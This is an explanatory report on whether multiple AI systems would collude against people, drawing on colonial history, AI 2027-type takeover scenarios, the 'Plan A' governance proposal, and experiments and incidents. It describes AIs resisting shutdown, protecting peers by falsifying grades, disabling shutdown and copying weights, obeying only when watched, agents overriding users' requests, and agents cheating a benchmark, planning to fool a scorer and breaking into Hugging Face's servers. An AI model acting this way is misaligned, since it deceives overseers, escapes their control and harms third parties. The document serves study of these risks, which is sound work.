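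The conquerors were divided too. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war before they had finished conquering Peru. Yet no local ruler exploited these quarrels well enough to prevail. Kokotajlo is not sure why, but supposes that the Spaniards were united in the ways that mattered. He expects AIs could likewise take over the world while competing fiercely with each other.

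The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés to get rid of the Aztecs. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. So weaker parties can lose their independence by accepting help from a strong outsider against each other. Kokotajlo imagines a similar scenario in which a human faction with AI advisers defeats its rivals and the advisers end up in charge.

Matthew Barnett objected that disease explains most of the Spanish success. Smallpox had devastated the societies that Cortés and Pizarro attacked, whereas until the late nineteenth century Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. For a time he limited his conclusion to periods of chaos, but he dropped that limit after reading three histories of the conquests. He still says that one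 set of cases proves nothing about AI.

### Rival empires and the states between them

Africa in the 1880s is a closer match for a world of many AIs, because several strong powers with opposed interests faced many weaker ones. In November 1884, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck opened a conference in Berlin at which fourteen governments, none of them African, discussed trade and territory in Africa. The agreement they signed the following February opened the Congo basin to trade by all nations. It also required any government making a new claim on the African coast to notify the other signatories and establish enough authority there to protect existing rights.

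The conference drew few borders. Empires settled most of them later, often in agreements between two of them, and by 1914 Europeans ruled about nine-tenths of the continent. The empires were still rivals, and Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan. They couldn't see each other's intentions directly. Each only had to recognise that accepting a rival's claim was better for it than fighting over it, and to watch whether the rival kept to the bargain. Strong powers can therefore shut weaker ones out of a deal with ordinary diplomacy, without the mutual inspection that Yudkowsky expects among AIs.

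The empires also cooperated to keep Africans weak. In Brussels in 1890, they agreed to restrict sales of modern guns across much of Africa, which limited what an African ruler could gain by playing one empire against another. Some rulers tried anyway. Samori Touré, who had built a large state in West Africa, sought British support against France and did not get it.

Ethiopia did better. Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy in 1889. The Italian text required him to conduct foreign relations through Italy, but the Amharic text only allowed it. Italy claimed that the treaty made Ethiopia its protectorate, and Menelik rejected the claim. By then he had obtained large numbers of modern rifles, many from France and Italy itself. In 1896 his army defeated the Italians at Adwa, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

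Rivalry helped Menelik get the guns, but he also needed an army that could use them. The protection from this rivalry weakened in 1906, when Britain, France and Italy agreed on their respective interests in Ethiopia without including Menelik in the negotiations. When Italy invaded again in 1935, Britain and France wanted Italian support against Germany and did little to stop the invasion. Italy occupied the country until 1941.

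Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Its kings signed trade treaties with many Western powers, modernised the government and gave up territory to keep the rest. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok. Britain did not defend Siam, which surrendered its claim to most of what is now Laos. Three years later, Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into Siam's central valley without the other's consent. Siam was not a party to this agreement, but it helped Siam survive because both empires preferred a buffer to a shared border there. Strong powers acting together can thus protect a weaker one if they want it left alone. By the refusal test, Siam's independence was real but partial. It never became a colony, but it ceded more land to France in 1907 and to Britain in 1909.

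The comparison with AI is imperfect in several ways, some of which favour people. People still own and run the data centres that AIs need and could shut them down, whereas Africans had no similar power over Britain. AIs also have human principals, while the empires never worked for the Africans. A misaligned AI, though, may be more like Cortés, who invaded Mexico in defiance of his superiors.

Other differences favour the AIs. Empires needed African labour and crops, while AIs that ran their own factories might need nothing from people. Empires also answered to parliaments and newspapers in which some people objected to the worst abuses. AIs might be able to bind themselves to a deal more firmly than any treaty could. The conquest of Africa took decades, which gave Menelik time to arm, but AIs might leave people much less time.

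### Two AIs and a joint successor

Scenario writers can build such differences into their stories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 becomes misaligned, and the company's researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence of it. The story then splits into two endings.

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Early in 2028, the Chinese model DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against people. Each warns its own government about the other country's weapons, and both governments let AIs run more of their armies and factories.

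In 2029, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The governments believe its goal will be for both countries to flourish, but it pursues a compromise between the goals of the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Before the treaty, this world has two rival governments as well as two rival AIs. The governments' competition makes people less safe, because each hands power to its AI out of fear of the other.

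In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company cuts off the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, and researchers question the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, much as Drexler would expect when AIs cannot communicate. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and eventually develops an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4.

DeepCent-2, still misaligned, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest in return for betraying China. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, enforces the deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why neither side would back out while replacing its old AIs. A side that backed out with 30 per cent of its AIs replaced would have to fight those replacements as well as all of its opponent's AIs.

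People survive in this ending, but few keep much power. Safer-4 answers to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the president. Around 2030, China's own AI systems help overthrow its government, and the United States comes to control a world government.

### Three close American rivals

A later scenario, written with help from Kokotajlo and others at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, changes two of the assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists shutdown.

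The extra companies bring variety. Elaris wants to protect its reputation for reliability, so for a time it keeps its models' reasoning readable while the others give this up for speed. It then uses NeuroMorph's research to train an aligned model, Elara-3. But NeuroMorph and Elaris merge in October 2027 to catch up with OpenBrain. In November the president orders the sale of most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, leaving a single national project where there were three close rivals less than a year earlier.

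Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's model Deep-1, which is also misaligned, talks to the copy in secret. The two combine hundreds of thousands of their instances across DeepCent's systems. Neither could seize power alone, so neither gains by betraying the other. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 improves until DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

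After the American and Chinese authorities stop using Agent-4, it publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. It tells them that the United States wants to dominate the world, and that they can switch Agent-4 off whenever they like. The United States competes by offering governments that accept inspections a share of 15 per cent of its AI computing power. Many take the American offer, but more than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, use Agent-4.

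These governments are doing roughly what Menelik did when he used one foreign power's guns to resist another. Unlike Menelik's rifles, Agent-4 has goals of its own, and it uses its new position to gain control of weapons. In December, after an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre fails to start a wider war, Agent-4 and Deep-2 offer Elara-3 a deal. Elara-3 may do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of the resources in space, Agent-4 will get 25 per cent, and Elara-3 will get the other 25 per cent to manage for the United States and its allies.

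The table compares the four bargains in these stories.

| Negotiators | What each side can threaten | Which people know | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | A costly war between their countries | Both governments know only the public treaty. | Both AIs are misaligned, and people cannot check their successor's goals. |
| Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | War, in which Safer-4's side is stronger | The White House knows everything, and Beijing knows only the public treaty. | OpenBrain slows down and solves alignment in time. |
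| Agent-4 and Deep-1 | To withhold help that the other needs | Nobody | Deep-1 already runs most of DeepCent and can evade its monitors. |
| Agent-4 and Deep-2 with Elara-3 | The pair have drones, missiles and engineered viruses; Elara-3 will soon outgrow them. | The White House knows everything, and the other governments know only the public treaty. | Elara-3 is aligned and wants to avoid a war's deaths. |

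The final split gives the misaligned pair 75 per cent of space, which is surprisingly generous because they had put their chance of a takeover at only 10 per cent. If they valued space in proportion to their share, any offer above 10 per cent would beat fighting. If Elara-3's side had the remaining 90 per cent chance of winning everything, and valued its share by the square root of its size, it would accept any share of at least 81 per cent (0.9²). On those assumptions, the pair should get between 10 and 19 per cent. An AI that cares about people is easier to threaten with harm to them, and most of the difference has to come from Elara-3's concern for the people a war would kill, even if its side won.

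The aligned AI, Elara-3, still makes a large difference. When only misaligned AIs bargain, as in the race ending, nobody represents people and they die. When Elara-3 takes part, people keep Earth and a quarter of space, and one government learns the truth. But Deep-2 and Agent-4 abandon the countries that relied on them, and the story ends with a world government led by the United States.

The author also tried an ending without a joint successor and one in which the successor upheld the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, though the author admits this may only reflect a "lack of imagination". The author was also unsure whether the deal would hold or collapse into world war, and let it hold largely because that was easier to model.

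### Spreading AI on purpose

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", which its authors call a recommendation, not a prediction. In this story, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan also involves "spreading power across more companies and countries", in the words of Axios' *First look* (2026). It does not rely on the number of AIs alone to keep power spread out, and adds these conditions:

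- The United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and move almost all existing ones into data centres that both can audit. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives the planners' estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of them.
- AI companies publish their research but not their models' weights. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary* (2026), quotes the reasons: secret projects could build on published weights, and anyone could strip out the safeguards.
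- Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same time, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts.
- AIs work inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do.
- Governments also limit economic growth so that neither country leaves the other behind. As Alexander points out, if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America's economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years.
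- Governments can destroy the new chips if the deal fails. China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where each would rather destroy its chips than let the other capture them.
- Citizens receive a growing payment from the state, since only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37.

Having AIs watch each other works only if the watchers do not collude with the AIs they watch. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), one commenter suggested that if every AI in a data centre were misaligned, they could work together to build their own superintelligence. The plan therefore needs at least some AIs that are aligned and able to recognise what the others are doing.

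Spreading AI also makes a collapse of the treaty more dangerous. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), Davidson warns that during the 2030s more and more companies and countries would acquire the chips and software for a dangerously fast race to superintelligence. They would also know about research methods that the treaty had banned, and could start using them almost at once. The plan therefore depends heavily on being able to destroy the chips.

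A commenter writing on behalf of the planners estimated about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would break down or badly weaken before it achieved its purpose, and about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project would reach the level of top experts undetected. Kokotajlo estimated in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that even if governments adopted the plan, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments may not adopt it. Mowshowitz cites critics who doubt that China would accept permanent second place or that America would give up its lead.

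Power would also be spread less widely than the AIs. The United States and China would set the rules, and other countries would get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but hardly any vote. Alexander calls including them "a nice gesture", because no other country can do much with AI. These countries would be better off than the African states after the Berlin Conference, but they too would live under rules negotiated by others.

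Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, the plan gives the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make everyday policy. An AI could then refuse a president who ordered a nuclear launch during a coup. That would stop one leader from overruling everyone else by force, but governments would no longer be fully independent centres of power, because one government could hold out against another's demand only if the AIs supported it.

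## Controlled experiments on AIs that side with each other

The AIs in these scenarios make deals with one another because the writers thought they would. Researchers can instead give real models a chance to help each other and count how often they do.

AIs can side with each other in several ways. One model can protect another AI from shutdown even if the other AI does nothing. Several AIs can coordinate for profit, as when pricing agents keep prices high. AIs with different principals can also act together to take power from people, as Yudkowsky expects. Evidence of one of these behaviours is at best weak evidence of another. For example, a model that lies to save another AI might lie just as readily to save a person.

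### Protecting another AI from shutdown

Peer-preservation means acting against instructions to keep another model from shutdown or deletion. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models for it: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model worked for an invented AI company and received a routine task. In some scenarios it graded a second AI, the peer, whose work was bad enough to fail, and a failing grade would lead to the peer's shutdown. In others its task was to move or delete files on a server that held the peer's weights. The instructions never asked the model to protect the peer.

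The only information about the peer came from company records or from notes on its past work with the model. A good peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral peer 5.2 and a bad peer 2.1. The six scenarios gave models the chance to misreport the peer's results, disable its shutdown, obey only when people seemed to be watching, or copy its weights to another server.

All eight models protected peers in some conditions, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They protected even bad peers, though they protected good peers more. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a good peer's shutdown in 99.7 per cent of runs, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. These are the highest rates, not averages. Eight models, six scenarios and three kinds of peer make 144 combinations, so the highest rate could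 be very high even if most rates were low.

Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would end in a peer's shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Open refusal is still disobedience, but unlike with a falsified grade, people know about it and can do the job another way.

In at least some runs, the peer probably came from the same developer as the model. The abstract of Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances* describes the peer only as another model, but the paper quotes Gemini 3 calling its peer "Gemini Agent 2". The results are therefore not evidence that one company's AI would protect a rival's, behavior that would matter more in a world with many developers.

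According to Kahn, Potter and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The models might be playing a role, copying patterns in their training text, or overextending a rule against causing harm. They might also have a real tendency to preserve other models. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the researchers' institute, calls "peer-preservation" a descriptive label and does not claim that the models have intent.

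### Whether models protect people too

Another team repeated the tests on five of the models, using only the kinds of misconduct for which Potter and colleagues had found clear effects. It ran each combination of model, scenario and peer 50 times. In most scenarios, the models again protected good peers more than bad ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model behind its online service.

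The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. Chance also makes the rates uncertain. With 50 runs, a model that misbehaves half the time can easily have a measured rate anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent.

The second team then replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score, and kept the history of past work the same. Across four models, the rate of misconduct did not differ significantly between the version with an AI peer and the version with a human.

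Without this control, it would be easy to mistake a general reluctance to harm colleagues for solidarity among AIs. If the models favored AIs over people, they should protect AIs more, but they protected both equally. This fits better with models applying a rule against harm too broadly, or copying the way people in stories stand up for their workmates. In Yudkowsky's scenario, twenty superintelligences cooperate with each other and exclude people, but these models showed no sign of treating AIs and people differently in that way.

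The control cannot rule out a modest preference for AIs. With 50 runs in each condition and rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 20 percentage points. The models also met the AI and the human in separate runs, so they never had to choose between them.

Peer-preservation is a problem for people who use AIs to check other AIs, as Drexler proposes, even if solidarity among AIs doesn't cause it. An inflated grade misleads the laboratory whether the grader was loyal to AIs or kind to everyone. The plan might still work if the laboratory hid the consequences of a bad grade from the grader, or didn't tell it about any past work with the AI it was grading.

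The second team also found that larger models in the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, tended to protect peers less, though the decline was uneven. This could be because larger models follow instructions better, or because they more often recognise a test. When given more time to reason, Gemini 3 Flash copied weights more, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less.

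In 99 per cent of the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead, so misunderstanding does not explain its behaviour. The exact percentage may be somewhat inaccurate because a small language model classified the transcripts.

Successive stages of training changed the kind of misconduct more than the amount. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the rates of the four kinds totaled 16.3 points after the first stage tested and 15.1 after the last. Copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while obeying only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that checked only for copying would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem.

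### The effect of company

Knowing about a peer can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 with and without information about a peer. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1 per cent of runs without this information and 43 per cent of runs with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 83 per cent.

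Kahn reports a similar result from Potter and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1 per cent of runs when alone and in 31 per cent when it had information about a peer. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". A developer that tests models one at a time could therefore underestimate how often they will resist shutdown in groups. A peer does not make every model resist, however. Yang found that some models got round the instructions, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied fully.

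All these settings are artificial. Few real companies keep a file that scores the trust between two AIs, and a model that recognises a test may behave the way the researchers seem to want. The invented company in Potter and colleagues' tests is called OpenBrain, like the company in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs conspire. If a model's training text included that scenario, the name might prompt it to behave similarly.

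A Google DeepMind team found that models in earlier reports schemed to save themselves largely because prompts stressed how important their goal was. Without this emphasis, the scheming almost disappeared. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who led the research on peer-preservation, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights often. The copying therefore doesn't require special laboratory software, but the scenarios were still invented.

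### Private channels within a team

A model that saves a peer gets nothing in return, but *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which some members could gain at the others' expense. The agents had to divide up software tasks, arrange meetings, or schedule patients and share supplies between hospitals. All had instructions to maximise one joint score.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting a use for it. They measured talk and action separately. A language model rated the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. To measure action, the researchers calculated how many points each agent lost by not making the best choice for itself, given what the others did. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average loss minus the pair's average loss. If the others lose 6 points each and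 the pair lose 4 each, the advantage is 2.

| Effect of adding a private channel, across 19 models | Average change | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion rating of the messages | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |
| The pair's advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |

The channel clearly changed what the agents wrote but did not reliably change who gained. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, at least 11 models would show a rise about 32 per cent of the time. Nakamura and colleagues then ran one model, GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times instead of 10 and found a significant gain of 2.18 points. They treat this result as exploratory because they had picked the model for its high first result.

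Even the change in the messages may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one example, an agent tells its partner which job it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. A private channel also lets two agents communicate more, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. This doesn't count as collusion under the narrow definition, because the agents were following instructions. It does show that many models can exploit a team when told to, though some planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions.

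An agent's position also affected how much harm it could do. In the hospital setting, the researchers told some groups to damage the joint result even at their own expense. Groups that included the agent in charge of supplies raised the whole system's loss (where 0 is the best possible result) to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for teams without saboteurs. Groups made up only of hospital departments usually did less damage. One agent at a bottleneck, like the town council that controls the pumps, can matter more than several elsewhere.

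The researchers could reduce collusion significantly by auditing the private channel or by checking agents' claims against shared records. This supports Drexler's view that whoever controls the channels can make plotting harder. Controlling the channels helps less if the agents create their own, as OpenAI's agents did when they built a message board in 2026.

### High prices without an agreement

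All the agents in *COLOSSEUM* had the same overall goal. Pricing experiments come closer to a world of separate principals, because each agent works for a different firm and the firms compete.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised March 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for rival firms over repeated rounds. Without being told to collude, the models reached prices above the competitive level, the level at which no firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' concern about starting a price war.

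Economists had already found that simpler programs, which learn by trial and error, can arrive at high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that those programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) says that language models may reach high prices faster, and under differently worded instructions. A firm could therefore start using a language model without months of losses while the model learned.

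These agents cost customers money, but they do not betray their principals. Each firm earns more than it would in a price war, and its owner can replace the agent or order a price cut. The experiments show that AIs can in effect combine against other people while serving their own principals, but not that they would combine against the people who command them.

Such prices may be harder to keep up if the agents differ, which is the subject of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. The cartel formula, applied to unequal shares, shows why. A firm with discount factor δ stays in the cartel only if its share s of the joint profit satisfies

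s ≥ 1 − δ.

To keep colluding, a patient firm with δ = 0.9 needs at least 10 per cent of the profit, and an impatient one with δ = 0.4 needs at least 60 per cent. If they split the profit equally, the impatient firm will undercut the other. Giving the patient firm 35 per cent and the impatient one 65 per cent would satisfy both, but agents that only watch each other's prices have no easy way to propose this. AIs that differ in their goals and patience may therefore need to communicate before they can collude.

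### One agent for each person

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested giving each user a separate agent when all the users could gain from a sensible compromise. They used 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for software changes, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends sharing a food order or booking. They compared a single coordinator serving every user, a team with one agent per user that could exchange messages, and a silent team with one agent per user that could not.

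The table gives results for two Claude models. The budget and software scores are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic score is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
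| Software queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. When sharing the computing budget, silent teams achieved 7 per cent of the best result with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

The teams failed for several reasons. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as budget teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. In the fourth setting, another agent had nearly always sent the user's request to the agent responsible for ordering, but that agent had the message in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it placed the order. Messages did not always help in the clinic, where silent Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with about 70 per cent for teams that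 could talk.

Some agents also acted against other agents' users. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher overall, because the interference freed computing power for other work. But a researcher cannot enforce a refusal if someone else's agent can stop their job.

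In the food and booking scenarios, agents made at least one change that went against the user's request in 65 to 77 per cent of team runs. Claude agents also made baseless claims about people in more than half of their runs. A Claude model judged which claims were baseless, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human judgements.

The agents often failed to cooperate even when cooperation was allowed and would have helped their users, so none of this looks like AIs uniting against people. Each team ran on copies of one model, which should have made the agents especially good at predicting each other, but they still could not agree on which jobs came first.

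Simple changes closed much of the gap. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84, when they were given stricter booking rules and told to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Adding a team leader with instructions to rank jobs by value let Claude teams beat the coordinator in budget groups of four and eight. So today's disorganisation is weak protection against AIs acting together, and agents that learn to share a calendar well could use the same skills for purposes their users would reject.

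The results also give users a reason to share one agent. If a coordinator finishes twice as much work as separate agents do, researchers may give up their own agents and let it decide whose work comes first. The number of human principals stays the same, but each now depends on an agent that also answers to the others, and on whoever sets its rules.

### Models that read each other's programs

The theory of program equilibrium assumes that players can understand each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. The models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

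The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84 per cent of the time, so it wasn't relying on helpful labels. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. The task is simpler than the one two FairBots face, because an opponent that always cooperates does not react to anything.

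In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Each program received its opponent's code as it ran, and before each new stage the models could study the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Some models were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some that they could deceive whenever it helped.

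The deceptive agents took some points from the honest agents but did not substantially outperform their opponents. The honest agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponents' methods.

The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models moved towards simple rules, such as cooperating first and then repeating the opponent's last move. These rules rely on the history of play, so people could follow them too. Mutual inspection was available, but ordinary reciprocity was usually good enough.

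Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kind of agent would spread if successful kinds became more common. If kind i makes up a fraction x of the population, its fraction changes at the rate

x × (average payoff of kind i − average payoff of the population).

For example, a kind that makes up 40 per cent of the population and earns 2.8 when the average is 2.5 grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In the prisoner's dilemma, honest and deceptive populations were both stable, and the starting mix determined which kind won. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both other kinds. Readable code therefore did not guarantee honest cooperation, which fits Tennenholtz's proof that many outcomes can be stable.

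These games had only two players, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave coalitions to future work. Larger groups require much more accurate predictions. In a group of twenty, an AI that judged each of the others correctly 88 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would judge all nineteen correctly only about 9 per cent of the time (0.88¹⁹). At 99.5 per cent accuracy, it would do so about 91 per cent of the time. Newer models may well be more accurate than o4-mini, so they could form coalitions that were impractical for it.

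The models also read short programs rather than each other's weights. A person can read the same programs, and could ask a trusted model to explain them. The experiment is therefore closer to a world where people and AIs both use readable contracts than to one where only AIs can inspect each other.

### Joint action against people

None of these experiments gave AIs with separate principals a chance to take power from people together. The table compares what each one offered.

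| Experiment | Whom the AIs served | Who would lose if the AIs helped each other |
|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | One company | The company |
| Nakamura and colleagues | One team with a joint goal | The rest of the team |
| Fish and colleagues | Competing firms | The firms' customers |
| Paliskara and colleagues | A different person each | Usually nobody, since a good compromise would help the group |
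| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Nobody; each played for points | Nobody outside the game |

A direct test would need AIs from different developers, with different goals and separate principals. The AIs would have to gain by combining against people, and the people would need something to offer an AI that refused. A small version could use the town that sells electricity to two AIs, with models from rival developers bidding for the electricity and human volunteers running the town.

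Researchers could then let the bidders exchange messages or read each other's instructions, and see whether the price fell. They could also let the town promise to cut off the supply after two low bids, or reward a bidder that reported a pact. To separate loyalty to AIs from ordinary bargaining, they could replace one AI bidder with a person and keep the payoffs the same. If the AIs made pacts with human bidders as often as with each other, profit would explain the pacts better than solidarity would.

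## Coordination observed outside controlled experiments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing hundreds of AI agents separately when they found one another and broke into another company's servers. Nobody had set up a test of cooperation, so the incident shows what the AIs did when they happened to get a chance to work together. Pricing software is a useful contrast because competing firms use it.

### How the agents found one another

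OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

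Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. All of them got software from one shared store, where some noticed traces of other agents. On 8 July, one agent posted a request for help in the store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages there.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

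About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. On 19 July, instances of a third OpenAI model regained control of the store by using material that the earlier agents had left in it. An agent can therefore help others that start after it has stopped.

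### Leaders, volunteers and quarrels

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers, but hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped its servers held clues about how the scorer worked.

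The agent that started the board was running out of budget, the amount of work OpenAI allowed it. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The new agent received the first one's notes and became the main coordinator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

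The coordinator could not force anyone to obey, and its share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July. By then, other agents were leading the attack on Hugging Face, so shutting down the original coordinator would probably not have ended it.

To help the group learn how the scorer worked, some agents volunteered for experiments that could crash them or make them fail their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or had already seen the answer to their task, which the recruiters thought would disqualify them. One recruiter told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried to put off its experiment for two hours, and a third pressed it to keep its promise.

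These sacrifices were smaller than they sound. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would ruin that chance but raise the chances of 100 other agents by 1 percentage point each. On average, the group gains one pass and loses 0.05, so an agent that values every pass equally would volunteer. An agent that values only its own pass would refuse even this small loss, which suggests that the volunteers gave the others' success at least some weight. But that concern had limits. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its task, because it judged the risk of failing too high.

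The agents also interfered with each other's work. They developed rules that let an agent own a shared file, put a hold on changes or veto a plan. When the owner of a file in one team stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky plan. A third found its work overwritten despite a hold and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

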